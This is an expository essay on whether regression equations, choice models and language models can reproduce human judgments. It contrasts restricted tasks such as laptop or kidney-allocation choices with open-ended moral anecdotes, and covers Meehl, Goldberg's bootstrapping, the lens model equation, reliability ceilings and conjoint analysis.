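# Can Computational Models Reproduce Human Judgment? Restricted and Open-Ended Domains Compared

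## What counts as reproducing a judgment, and what makes a domain restricted?

A computational model of human judgment is a procedure that takes a description of a case and returns the answer a person would give. Psychologists have built such models since the 1950s, when they began to fit regression equations to clinicians' judgments. Researchers now also use language models, neural networks that learn from large amounts of text, to predict whether people will call an action wrong. How well these models work depends heavily on the task. Some tasks come with a short list of facts and two options, while others require finding out what the facts and options are.

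A shopper who chooses between two laptops on a screen, given the price, battery life, weight and storage of each, is making a judgment in a restricted domain. The domain is open-ended when someone has to decide whether it was wrong of a friend to promise help with a house move and then never turn up.

The *judge* in each case is the person, expert or lay, whose judgments the model should reproduce. A *cue* is a piece of information about the case that the judge or the model can use. The laptop screen shows four cues per machine, while nobody can say in advance how many the broken promise contains. A *criterion* is a fact, learned later or known independently, that one can use to score a judgment's accuracy. "Which laptop will still work in five years?" has a criterion, because one can check in five years. "Which one do you want?" has no criterion, and neither does the question about the friend,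 or at least none that everybody accepts. One can therefore score a model's answer to such a question only by whether it matches the judge's.

These terms come from a research tradition that *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021) traces to 1955. In the basic method, researchers show one judge many cases that vary on the same cues, then fit an equation that predicts the judgments from the cues. The equation is a *model of the judge* because it is fitted to the person's judgments rather than to what turned out to be true.

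### What a restricted task fixes in advance

The designer of the laptop task sets the options (these two machines), the cues (these four facts) and the form of the answer (one click) before the shopper sees anything. The designer also sets the population of cases. If each fact can take three values, there are 81 possible laptops, and every case given to the model is one of the 6,561 ways to put one on the left of the screen and one on the right.

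The broken promise comes with none of this. The judge has to decide which questions to ask, such as whether the friend called, whether she had an emergency or a better invitation, and whether the other person had let her down the month before. The possible answers aren't fixed either, since people might say "wrong", "wrong but forgivable" or "not wrong, though she owes you an apology". In *Concepts, Structures, and Goals*, Lynch, Ashley and colleagues count a problem as ill-defined when its essential concepts are underspecified or open-textured, so that the solver has to recharacterize them before making progress. "Promise" and "wrong" seem to be concepts of this kind.

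A *restricted domain* is a task in which someone fixes the options, the cues and the form of the answer before the judge sees a case. In an *open-ended domain*, the judge must also work out which facts matter, what the options are or what form an answer may take.

A task can be open in one respect and closed in another. If the shopper uses a website with four hundred laptops and thousands of customer reviews, the options are still listed, but the cues are not. If the broken promise is described in a paragraph with two answer buttons below it, the possible answers are fixed, but the reader still has to find what matters in the story. Much of the data on everyday moral judgment is similarly open in its cues and closed in its answers, including *Scruples* (2020), a collection of verdicts on 32,000 real-life anecdotes.

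### Small worlds and ill-structured problems

The distinction between restricted and open-ended domains predates the models. The statistician Leonard Savage needed a version of it for his theory of rational choice, first published in 1954. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, illustrates the theory with an omelet. Five good eggs are in the bowl, and a sixth, possibly rotten, lies beside it. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. These three acts and the two possible states of the egg, good or rotten, make a table with six cells. Each cell holds a consequence, such as "five-egg omelet, and a saucer to wash". Savage called a simplified situation like this a *small world*. It ignores some of the distinctions in a larger world. This table, for example, leaves out the size of the egg and the mood of the household.

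In a small world, a person can follow the proverb "look before you leap" and plan for every contingency. Savage thought the proverb was preposterous outside a small world. Taken literally, it would require a person to choose one policy for the rest of their life, and following it is too difficult even when planning a picnic or playing chess. *Making decisions in large worlds* also defines a large world as one in which a person cannot plan for some contingencies in advance. Savage admitted that he had no general rule for choosing a small world, and suspected that the choice depends on judgment and experience.

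His other example is similar to the laptops. Jones can buy a sedan for a thousand dollars, buy a convertible for the same price, or keep the money. The value of each option depends on uncertain events, though all three look like sure things. The convertible is fragile, and worth buying only if Jones gets the long holiday somewhere warm he hopes for. A sickness in the family would make any car a mistake, and fear of inflation would make almost any car a good idea. So even an ordinary consumer choice, examined closely, extends beyond its small world. It stays small in an experiment because the researcher shows only a few attributes and the participant accepts that limit.

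Savage asked how a consistent person should choose, not how to predict what a person will choose. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon came closer to the modeller's question by asking which problems a computer program could take on. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) lists six marks of a well-structured problem. There is a definite test for a proposed solution. The starting point, the goal and everything in between can be represented, as can the possible moves and any knowledge the solver might acquire. If the problem involves acting on the outside world, the representation captures the laws of that world exactly. Finally, all of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search. Designing a house fails nearly every condition. For example, there is no test at the outset for a good house, and no list of materials would be complete, even one like Simon's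 that includes ice and camel's hides.

Simon denied that there was any real boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems. Choosing a single chess move is a fairly well-structured problem, but playing a whole game is not, because the opponent's replies keep changing the problem. An architect, too, spends most of the day on small, definite subproblems such as the heating, while memory and reference books supply new requirements. Simon concluded that ill-structured problems need no new kind of mental process. In his account, the world mostly presents ill-structured problems, which become well structured "only in the process of being prepared for the problem solvers".

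Simon argued that preparing a problem is not the real work of solving it, because if it were, only the first of a run of similar tasks would be hard. But he granted that much of the effort in problem solving goes into structuring the problem. This matters for models of judgment because in a restricted task the researcher has already done the structuring. A good score on such a task is evidence that the model weighs the listed facts as people do, but it doesn't show whether the model could have picked those facts out of a story.

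### Moral and restricted are separate questions

Moral judgments, like consumer choices, can belong to a restricted domain. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In their first experiment, each patient had four features: decades of life to gain, number of child dependents, daily alcoholic drinks before diagnosis, and serious crimes committed. Each feature took three values, which again gives 81 possible patients and 6,561 comparisons. The task has the same formal structure as the laptop task, but it is also plainly moral, since participants judge who *should* get the kidney and somebody may die waiting.

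Non-moral judgments can also be open-ended. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to predict how 1,052 American adults would answer survey questions on topics such as politics, religion, family and confidence in institutions. An AI interviewer talked with each person for about two hours, and a language model then used the transcript to answer as that person would. These judgments are open-ended because, although the survey fixes the possible answers, it doesn't limit which facts about a person's life bear on them.

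| | Restricted | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-moral** | Accounting students rate job offers, each with the same 19 attributes, in a study that Doherty and colleagues describe | Adults answer survey questions, and a model predicts the answers from a long interview, as in Park and colleagues |
| **Moral** | People choose which of two patients gets a kidney, as in Boerstler and colleagues | People give verdicts on anecdotes from real life, as in *Scruples* |

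Regression models of expert judgment mostly belong in the top left cell, and the Moral Machine, a large online survey about whom a driverless car should spare, belongs in the bottom left. The examples in the right-hand column fit less neatly, because both have fixed answers and some questions in a general social survey are moral ones. The table is still useful for separating the effect of moral content from that of openness. If models do well on laptops and badly on broken promises, either could be the cause, and we can tell which only by looking at the other two cells.

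### What "reproduce" can mean

If a model says that the friend did wrong and most people agree, the model has matched the group's judgment, but it may not have captured how any individual differs from the group. In Park and colleagues' study, always giving the most common answer to each of 150 survey questions matched 59.3% of individual answers, with no knowledge of any individual. A language model given a person's demographic details matched only 60.4%. Given the interview and the person's answers to other survey questions, it matched 72.8%, so it had learned something about the person.

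Matching a group can also mean more than one thing. A model can get the majority view right on every question and still make the population look more uniform than it is. Park and colleagues measured eight sample-wide distortions, including inaccurate averages, too little variation, and attitudes that match ideology too closely. The interview and survey material closed a median of 53.5% of the gap between the demographic simulations and the real participants.

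A standard for reproducing judgment must also specify which cases the model has to match. An equation with enough coefficients can fit any set of past choices, so researchers keep some cases out of the fitting and test the model on those *held-out cases*. Passing this test shows that the model works on new cases of the same kind. A laptop equation that passes still can't account for a repair guarantee, because it has no weight for one. Predicting judgments on new kinds of cases is a harder standard, and a more relevant one for open-ended domains, where new considerations keep turning up.

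Park and colleagues' study contains a version of this contrast. A smaller language model trained on other participants' answers to the same questions scored 75.2%, while the larger model, without that training, scored 72.8%. The larger model's ability is arguably more useful despite its lower score, because anyone with a new question has no earlier answers to train on.

All of this concerns *verdicts*, the final answers without the reasons for them. A model might call the friend's conduct wrong because she gave no warning, or because stories containing the word "promised" usually end in blame. Researchers can partly test whether a model shares the judge's reasons. In the job-offer study, eleven of the forty students came back and tried to pick out the weights that described their own ratings from a table of all forty sets. Seven succeeded, though a guess would be right only about one time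 in forty, so the weights meant something to the people they described. In another study, forty faculty members wrote down the weights they believed they used in setting salaries. For all forty, the fitted weights predicted their decisions better than the weights they had written down. Since a judge's own account can match their verdicts less well than a model does, it is an awkward standard for deciding whether the model shares their reasons.

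The claim that a model shares the judge's mental process is stronger still. Doherty and colleagues say that hundreds of studies have produced equations that are useful for modeling judgments but do not mirror the mental operations behind them. The same gap exists for neural networks. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) compares networks with human ratings of how authentic images look. It finds that networks can predict the ratings equally well and still yield different explanations. Matching human judgments therefore cannot establish which explanation, if any, describes how people make them.

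### How well any model could do

We shouldn't expect a perfect score from any model, because people disagree with one another and with themselves. The best score a model could reach is called the *ceiling*.

Suppose a hundred people read the same story about the friend, and seventy call her conduct wrong. A model that knows only the story can't tell who will give which answer, so it predicts individuals best by answering "wrong" for everyone. It will be right 70% of the time, but its predictions will describe a group in which everybody agrees. Predicting "wrong" for a random 70% of the people would reproduce the split, but would be right about individuals only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Researchers who report that a model "matches human judgment" should therefore specify whether they mean that it predicts individual answers or that it reproduces the distribution of answers in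 the group.

The 70% limit applies only to a model that has no information about the people. If the thirty dissenters are always those who put family emergencies first, a model given this information can do better, and its limit is then each person's consistency. Boerstler and colleagues measured both limits by showing participants certain pairs of patients repeatedly, in up to ten sessions over two weeks, with the layout shuffled to make them less likely to notice. In one pair, patient A stood to gain five years of life and had waited seven years, while patient B stood to gain ten, had waited three, and had two elderly dependents. Patient A received 71.9% of the choices, but individuals stuck to their own more frequent choice 87.9% of the time. On this pair, a model given only the patients' details can therefore predict at most 71.9% of choices, while a model of each participant could predict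 up to about 88%.

That second figure is a little too high because the researchers worked out each person's usual choice from the same answers they then scored. Someone who tossed a coin for all twenty repetitions would score about 59%, not 50%. The choice of cases matters more. On three pairs that the researchers had picked to be uncontroversial, agreement between people and consistency within them were both around 99%, so a test made up of such pairs would make almost any model look better than it is.

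Ratings on a scale need a different calculation. Suppose a judge rates the same set of stories for wrongness on two occasions, and the two sets of ratings correlate at 0.64. In classical test theory, each rating is the sum of a stable part and random error. If the ratings have a variance of 1, the stable part has a variance of 0.64, because it is all that the two occasions share. A perfect model would predict the stable part exactly, so its predictions would have a standard deviation of 0.8, the square root of 0.64, and a covariance of 0.64 with a single set of ratings. The correlation would then be 0.64 / (0.8 × 1) = 0.8, and no model can exceed that except by luck.

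A model can therefore predict a judge better than the judge's own second attempt does (0.8 against 0.64 here). The same holds for yes/no answers. Someone who says "wrong" nine times out of ten gives the same answer on two occasions 82% of the time, but a model that always says "wrong" matches their answer 90% of the time. Park and colleagues' participants gave the same survey answer two weeks later in 79.5% of cases. The researchers rightly treat this figure as a benchmark for consistency, since the highest accuracy a model could reach may well be above it.

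Averaging several people's ratings raises the ceiling because their errors partly cancel. With four ratings per story instead of one, the perfect model's correlation rises from 0.8 to about 0.94. *SCRIBE* (2026), which collected ratings of 323 items, estimates that a reliability of 0.90 would take about 14 raters per item when people see the item out of context and 25 to 29 when they see it in context. When the target is an average, "as good as a human" is also a modest claim, because a single rater's judgments contain error. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) therefore distinguishes two ceilings, one for a typical rater compared with the consensus of the others, and a stricter one for an ideal model with no error of its own.

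Moral judgments are unstable enough to affect what counts as reproducing them. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) had people judge the same sacrificial dilemmas three times, about a week apart. In these dilemmas, someone can save several lives by sacrificing others. According to Boerstler and colleagues, 8 to 20% of participants in that study switched between "should" and "should not".

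A score of 90% on kidney pairs and 75% on anecdotes might therefore reflect only greater disagreement about the anecdotes. Asking people the same questions again can reveal the ceiling for kidney pairs, which look much alike, but it works less well for vivid stories because readers will remember their first answers. *Scruples* instead estimates the ceiling from the spread of verdicts that different people gave on each anecdote. Its estimator gives the expected score of an "oracle" that is given the distribution of people's answers on each case but not which answer a particular person chose.

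## Can an equation stand in for an expert?

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways to make predictions about a patient or a student from the same facts. A clinician can form an opinion, or a formula can combine the facts with fixed weights. Meehl reviewed twenty studies, and in every one the formula did at least as well as the clinicians, even where the clinicians had more information.

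Researchers usually build formulas of this kind from outcomes. They record who recovered or who graduated and work out which facts, or cues, went with success, so the formula predicts the outcome without using any clinician's opinion. To model the clinician, they replace the outcomes with the clinician's judgments. Two other psychologists, Kenneth Hammond in 1955 and Paul Hoffman in 1960, pointed out that a simple weighted sum of the cues could predict an expert's judgments well. The next question was whether the sum could replace the expert.

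### Building the equation

In the oldest example, from the 1910s, a researcher named Hughes had experts rate 500 ears of corn in the spring, when people used such ratings to predict the size of the crop. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) reports that Hughes then built a model of a typical expert ("bootstrapping" here means replacing an expert with a model of that expert). The model's output correlated closely with the experts' ratings but only slightly with the actual yield, and its weights showed that the experts relied too much on the length of the ear. A model's match with the judge therefore has to be scored separately from its match with the outcome it is meant to predict.

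The method has changed little since. The researcher first finds out which cues the experts use, by asking several of them and by adding cues that they may use without noticing. An interviewer who thinks she is rating job skills, for instance, may be responding to an applicant's height or accent. The researcher then turns each cue into a number and has the expert judge many cases. Armstrong suggests at least 20 cases if the researcher invents them and more than 100 if they are real, because real cues tend to rise and fall together and it takes more data to separate their effects. Finally, a regression finds the numbers a and b₁ to bₙ in

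judgment = a + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + bₙXₙ

where each X is a cue and each b is its weight. The regression picks the weights that make the squared gaps between the equation's output and the expert's judgments as small as possible. No outcome enters the calculation.

### Goldberg's clinicians

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, asked whether such an equation could be more accurate than the person it imitates, even though it is fitted only to that person's judgments, errors included. People get tired, bored and distracted, so a psychologist on a suicide hotline may rate the same caller differently on two days. The equation always produces the same rating from the same cues. If the psychologist's lapses are random, they largely cancel out over many cases and have little effect on the weights.

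The data came from Meehl, who had collected the test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics, all with a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. Each profile consisted of scores on 11 scales of the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists saw only the profiles and rated each patient from least to most psychotic in 11 steps. Meehl had chosen the task because it looked hard for an equation. Clinicians believed that a score on one scale could change the meaning of a score on another, and a weighted sum cannot express that.

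Goldberg built a model of each psychologist by regressing that psychologist's ratings on the 11 scales. The average psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the average model's output correlated 0.31. The gain was small, but 26 of the 29 models were more accurate than the psychologists they were based on, according to Dawes's 1979 review, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*.

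The advantage also held on new cases. Goldberg built the models from some of the patients' data and compared them with the psychologists on the rest. According to Armstrong, models built from 86 cases were more accurate than 72% of the clinicians, and models built from 123 cases were more accurate than 79%. Using 215 cases brought no further gain.

The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings had a correlation of 0.35, better than the typical model. A model of this average did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging had already cancelled most of the individual lapses, so a model had few left to remove. If a clinic can have every case rated many times, an equation does not improve accuracy.

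### The lens model equation

A formula from 1964 shows where the model's advantage comes from. The psychologist Egon Brunswik had pictured judgment as an attempt to see a hidden fact through a lens made of cues. The criterion lies on one side of the lens and the judgment on the other, and both are related to the cues in the middle. One can therefore run two regressions on the same cues, one to predict the criterion and one to predict the judgments. Hammond and two colleagues worked out how the two regressions determine the judge's accuracy, and Ledyard Tucker put the result in the form that researchers still use:

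rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

- rₐ is the judge's accuracy, meaning the correlation between the judgments and the criterion.
- Rₑ is the correlation between the criterion and the best weighted sum of the cues for predicting it. The e stands for "environment".
- Rₛ is the correlation between the judgments and the best weighted sum of the cues for predicting them. The s stands for "subject", the person judging.
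- G is the correlation between the outputs of the two regressions. It is high when the judge weights the cues much as the outcomes would warrant.
- C is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. It is above zero when the judge picks up something true that the weighted sum misses, such as a telling combination of cues or a fact that the researcher left out.

Suppose a loan officer predicts which firms will go bankrupt, with G = 0.9, Rₑ = 0.7, Rₛ = 0.8 and C = 0. Her accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.50. If a linear model of her judgments replaces her, Rₛ becomes 1, because the model's output is a weighted sum of the cues. The second half of the formula is zero because √(1 − 1²) = 0, so the model's accuracy is G·Rₑ = 0.63.

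The model has the same errors in its weights as she does (G is still 0.9) and uses the same imperfect cues (Rₑ is still 0.7). All of the gain comes from removing the scatter of her judgments around her own policy.

When C is above zero, some of that scatter makes the loan officer's predictions more accurate. If C is 0.2 in this example, the second half of the formula adds 0.2 × 0.71 × 0.6, or about 0.09, and her accuracy rises to 0.59. The model's accuracy stays at 0.63. She matches the model when C is about 0.29, and above that, replacing her makes the predictions worse.

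Goldberg's clinicians show both effects, with averages of 0.68 for G, 0.46 for Rₑ, 0.77 for Rₛ and 0.08 for C. Multiplying the first three gives 0.24, and leaving out Rₛ gives 0.31, so perfect consistency adds 0.07. The models lose the second half of the formula, which is about 0.05. Meehl's clinicians were therefore partly right that a weighted sum would miss something, but they lost slightly more accuracy through inconsistency than they gained from their extra insight.

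Researchers often call Rₛ "consistency", which can mislead because a judge who faithfully follows a rule about combinations of cues will also have an Rₛ below 1. Only repeated cases can distinguish such a rule from carelessness. Goldberg summed up a decade of research by saying that a linear equation predicts a judge about as well as the judge's own repeated judgments do. That is impressive, but a perfect model would predict a judge better than the judge's second attempt does, so some of what the equation discards as noise is probably part of the judge's policy.

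Rₛ is the term that bears on whether a model reproduces judgment. It is also the only one of the five terms that researchers can calculate when there is no criterion, as in the broken promise example.

### Results across many tasks

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected these terms from 78 papers written between 1954 and 2006. The papers cover 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. The tasks range from weather forecasting to laboratory exercises with two abstract cues.

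| | Goldberg's clinicians | Average over tasks in Karelaia and Hogarth |
|---|---|---|
| Match between equation and judge (Rₛ) | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Match between the judge's weights and the best weights (G) | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Predictability of the criterion (Rₑ) | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| Insight that the equation misses (C) | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Accuracy of the judge (rₐ) | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Accuracy of the judge's model (G·Rₑ) | 0.31 | 0.64 |

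An average match of 0.80 means that the equations account for nearly two thirds of the variation in people's judgments (0.80² = 0.64). This figure somewhat overstates how well the equations would predict new judgments, because researchers calculated it from the same cases they used to fit the equations. In a quarter of the tasks, each person made 25 judgments or fewer. An equation with ten cues, fitted to 25 random ratings, would account for about 42% of their variation by chance. With three cues and 90 ratings, it would account for only about 3%. Most of the tasks had two or three cues, so the average is probably only modestly inflated.

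Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, analyzed a narrower set of 35 studies, leaving out those that gave the judges feedback, reasoning that professionals seldom get any. Over 52 tasks and 1,110 models of individual judges, the models' correlation with the criterion was on average 0.07 higher than the judges' (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.13). They report that the model did better in 42 of the 52 tasks, but the differences they list for each task are a little less favorable, with 35 positive, 11 negative and 6 that round to zero. In a smaller set of eleven comparisons, Armstrong found the model more accurate in eight, less accurate in one and tied in two.

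The evidence is mixed on whether models have a larger advantage over novices or over experts. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, the model's advantage is 0.11 over novices and only 0.01 over experts. C is 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices, which suggests that experts use valid information the equations don't capture. Kaufmann and Wittmann first found a similar gap, with an advantage of 0.12 over novices and 0.03 over experts. But when they corrected a subset of the data for measurement error, the order reversed, with an advantage of 0.22 over experts and 0.17 over novices. Only one of their studies gave experts and novices the same tasks, so the others can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the task.

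Differences between fields are no more certain. The model's average advantage was 0.00 in medicine, 0.02 in business, 0.11 in education and 0.14 in psychology. But the psychology figure depends on one study in which eight students predicted other people's attitudes and exam results. Without that study, and still weighting by number of judges, the advantage falls to about 0.02. The education figure depends heavily on a study in which 98 graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' first-year grades from ten measures. All 98 models were more accurate than their judges, and without this study the figure is about 0.05. Kaufmann and Wittmann found no clear evidence that the field matters.

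They do conclude that models do better when the criterion is objective, such as an actual bankruptcy (an advantage of 0.08), than when it is subjective, such as another doctor's opinion (0.03). But only four tasks had a subjective criterion, and their confidence interval is −0.19 to 0.25, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

### What a good fit proves

Hoffman called these equations *paramorphic*, meaning that a weighted average can simulate an expert's judgments even if the expert computes no such average, consciously or otherwise. For example, suppose a doctor looks for two warning signs, each present in half the patients and unrelated to the other, and orders a scan only if both are present. The best weighted sum for predicting the doctor's decisions gives each sign a weight of 0.5 and subtracts 0.25, so it outputs −0.25 for no signs, 0.25 for one and 0.75 for two. The equation has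 no term for the combination of signs, which is all the doctor responds to. Its outputs still correlate 0.82 with the doctor's decisions, slightly better than the average fit in Karelaia and Hogarth's collection.

Dawes's work on graduate admissions also casts doubt on the weights. The psychology department at the University of Oregon rated 111 students it had admitted between 1964 and 1967, on a scale from "dropped out in academic difficulty" to "outstanding". Dawes tried to predict these ratings from three facts in the original applications: a standardized test score, college grades and the selectivity of the college. A regression fitted to the outcomes reached a correlation of 0.38 on held-out students, while the admissions committee's own ratings reached 0.19. Putting the three facts on a common scale and adding them with equal weights reached 0.48.

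The committee's correlation is shaky because it rests on only 23 students, since the committee changed its rating scale from year to year. The sample also excludes everyone the committee turned down, which probably lowers the correlation. The success of equal weights is harder to dismiss. Regression weights depend partly on luck when there are few cases, and Dawes estimates that they need 15 or 20 cases per cue to outdo equal weights.

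Equal weights can also outperform a model of the judge. In 1974 Dawes and Bernard Corrigan reanalyzed four sets of data, including Goldberg's, and Armstrong reports that equal weights predicted the criterion better than the models of the judges did. Dawes and Corrigan also drew weights at random, keeping only the direction of each cue, so that a higher test score always counted in a student's favor. On average, these random equations were about as accurate as the models of the judges. The accuracy that Goldberg credited to the clinicians' captured policy therefore depends mainly on using relevant cues in the right direction, and little on the clinicians' particular weights.

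The reason is mostly arithmetic. Suppose one equation weights three cues on a common scale 3, 2 and 1, and another weights them equally. The two equations' outputs correlate 0.93 if the cues are unrelated, and 0.98 if each pair of cues correlates 0.5. A researcher with noisy human ratings would struggle to tell which equation fits better. Giving a cue the wrong sign lowers the correlation more. With unrelated cues and weights of 3, 2 and −1, the outputs correlate only 0.62 with those of the equal-weight equation.

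Equal weights can also be hard to beat when the aim is to predict the judgments themselves. Armstrong describes a study of how 38 New Zealand judges sentenced sex offenders. The researchers based a regression model on 67 offenders and 23 features of the offenders and their crimes, and tested it on 22 of the 67. The model was about as accurate as one that gave every feature the same weight. With fewer than three cases per feature, the regression had little chance of finding better weights.

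An individual's weights still mean something. The accounting students who could pick out their own weights from a table of forty sets were recognizing something real about their own judgment, which an equation with equal weights would have missed by predicting the same rating from all of them. But a high correlation on the usual kind of case is weak evidence that a model has found the right weights, and even weaker evidence that the judge weighs anything.

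### Choosing and coding the cues

In all of these studies, people did part of the work before the regression began. They decided which facts to record, turned them into numbers and knew whether a higher number meant a better or worse outcome. Dawes argues that experts are best at this work and poor at combining the facts afterwards. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived. A regression did, but it relied on the features that the same doctors had coded from the biopsies.

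How the inputs are coded can even decide whether the model or the judge is more accurate. Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years, using five financial ratios the officers had requested. The officers were right about 74% of the firms and their models were right about 72%, and 77% of the officers did better than their own models. Dawes calls this the only published exception he knows of to the usual result. Goldberg then noticed that many of the ratios had a few extreme values, rescaled them to reduce the distortion and fitted the models again. This time 72% of the models did better than their officers.

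In 211 of Karelaia and Hogarth's tasks, the researcher gave people the value of every cue. In 40 less restricted tasks, people had to infer the values and often identify the cues as well. The average match between equation and judge was almost the same, 0.81 in the first group and 0.79 in the second, but C rose from 0.03 to 0.13 and the model's advantage over the judge fell from 0.10 to 0.05. Among tasks with more than three cues, the match also fell, from 0.83 to 0.75. When people find their own cues, they seem to use true information that the researcher's equation lacks. Even these tasks are only partly open, because the researcher still had to choose a list of cues before fitting the equation.

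Meehl, whose work helped establish the case for formulas, also supplied the standard example of what they leave out. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. A sensible person would drop the prediction. The formula has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to have appeared in the data. Adding one would not help much, because the professor might instead have a sick child or a flight to catch, and nobody can list every such event.

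In a restricted task like the laptop choice, the designer rules such facts out. In an open-ended task, any case may involve a fact like the broken leg. The friend who never came to help with the move may have been in an ambulance. People don't always use such facts well, and some of the clinicians in Meehl's review had additional information but still did no better than the formula. But a person can at least recognize a decisive fact that no one listed.

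Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving out-of-population prediction*, studied a related problem, in which a whole population of cases differs from the one that supplied the data. They asked 1,440 Americans to forecast each month's average high temperature in three cities: one in the United States, one elsewhere in the northern hemisphere and one in the southern. Half the participants could first consult the temperature curve of an American city of their choice, which stood in for a model from the old population. The curve reduced their average error from 16.1 to 12.7 degrees Fahrenheit.

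The researchers then modeled each judge by fitting a smooth curve to the person's twelve forecasts for a city. Using the curve in place of the forecasts reduced the error by another 0.75 degrees for people without the American data and 0.63 degrees for people with it. The gain was largest for southern cities, and there was no clear gain for American ones. Replacing each forecast with the average of the months on either side had similar effects, so the benefit probably comes from smoothing out erratic answers, much as Goldberg would have expected. The experiment doesn't show that a model of a judge fitted to one population works for another, because the researchers fitted each model to new judgments about the new city and transferred only the American temperature curves between populations.

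People had to adapt those curves, and for cities in the Southern Hemisphere they needed to know that the seasons are reversed. A curve for Miami, applied unchanged to Sydney, puts midsummer in July. Most participants' adjustments made little difference to the error in these cities, but the adjustments made by the top-scoring tenth on a model of climate knowledge reduced it greatly. An equation fitted only to American cities could not have made that correction, because all of those cities are in the Northern Hemisphere.

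## How predictable are choices from a fixed menu?

A shopper who picks one of two laptops makes a choice instead of giving a rating, and may pick the other laptop tomorrow. A weighted sum like those that imitate clinicians can still describe the shopper's taste, but predicting a choice also requires turning the sum into a probability. In 1973, the economist Daniel McFadden set out the standard way to do this.

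The result is a *choice model*. It assigns a number, called a *part-worth*, to each level of each attribute, such as a price of $700 or a battery life of 12 hours. A laptop's part-worths add up to its overall value, V. The probability that the shopper picks laptop A over laptop B is then

P(A) = exp(V_A) / (exp(V_A) + exp(V_B))

This formula is the *logit* model. Suppose one shopper's part-worths are as follows:

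| | Laptop A | Laptop B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $900: 0.2 | $700: 0.7 |
| Battery life | 12 hours: 1.1 | 7 hours: 0.1 |
| Weight | 1.1 kg: 0.6 | 1.8 kg: 0.0 |
| Storage | 256 GB: 0.1 | 512 GB: 0.2 |
| Value (V) | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The values differ by 1, so the shopper picks A with a probability of 73%. If the price of A falls to $700, its value rises to 2.5 and the probability to 82%. Only the difference in value affects the prediction, so the model predicts an even split between two equally valued laptops, whether both are good or both are bad. Doubling every part-worth in the table would raise the 73% to 88% without changing which laptop the shopper prefers. The overall size of the part-worths therefore reflects how consistently the shopper chooses.

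McFadden derived the logit formula by assuming that a laptop's appeal at any moment is its value V plus a random amount, and that the shopper takes the more appealing laptop. The random amounts make the shopper's choices inconsistent. If they are independent and follow a certain skewed bell curve, the formula gives the exact probability of each choice. Goldberg's models of clinicians improved on the clinicians by removing their inconsistency, but a choice model has to predict how inconsistent choices will be.

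### Conjoint analysis

Market researchers often estimate part-worths with *conjoint analysis*. They choose the attributes and a few levels of each, then combine the levels into imaginary laptops so that price, weight and the rest vary independently, which they seldom do in real laptops. Each participant then chooses one laptop from each of perhaps a dozen pairs, and a computer searches for the part-worths that make those choices most probable. The researchers can use the part-worths to predict choices between laptops that nobody has seen. They can also average many people's predicted probabilities to estimate market shares.

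A dozen choices is not much data for estimating one participant's part-worths. With four attributes at three levels each, there are eight to estimate, because the researcher can fix one level of each attribute at zero and measure the other two against it. Researchers therefore often estimate everybody's part-worths together, starting each person at the group average and moving away from it only as far as that person's choices justify.

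To test the model, researchers hold back some pairs and count how many choices it predicts correctly. A score of 85% would be close to the best possible on pairs as hard as the difficult kidney choice of Boerstler and colleagues, but poor on pairs where one option is obviously better.

Predicting purchases is harder than predicting held-out pairs. In the experiment, the shopper sees every attribute, considers both laptops and spends no money. In a shop, she may overlook the better laptop or find it sold out, and $200 may matter more to her when she has to pay it. Because the experiment excludes these conditions, a conjoint model can have the right part-worths and still mispredict sales. Sales totals can also make a model look better than it is. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, point out that a model might correctly predict that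 a price cut will raise sales by 5% but not which customers will buy more.

### Two products and four experts

In an experiment published in 2014, the psychologists Benjamin Hilbig and Morten Moshagen used an even smaller product task. Participants chose between two products, each with a positive or negative rating from each of four experts. The experts' reliability ranged from 90% for the first to 60% for the fourth.

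Textbooks offer three strategies for such a task, and each can serve as the value in a logit model:

- *Weighted-additive*: add up the positive ratings, weighting the experts 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6.
- *Equal weighting*: count the positive ratings.
- *Take-the-best*: follow the most reliable expert who rates the two products differently. Weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 have this effect, because the last three add up to less than the first.

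In 2025 researchers used these data to test whether large models could help them find a strategy that fit the choices better. They measured fit with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the observed choices and higher for each adjustable parameter, so lower scores are better. They gave the data to DeepSeek-R1, a language model, which generated the hypothesis that participants count positive ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. Written as an equation, this strategy had an AIC of 181.7, lower than any of the three textbook strategies. But Centaur, a language model trained further on the records of 160 psychology experiments, had an AIC of 72.5.

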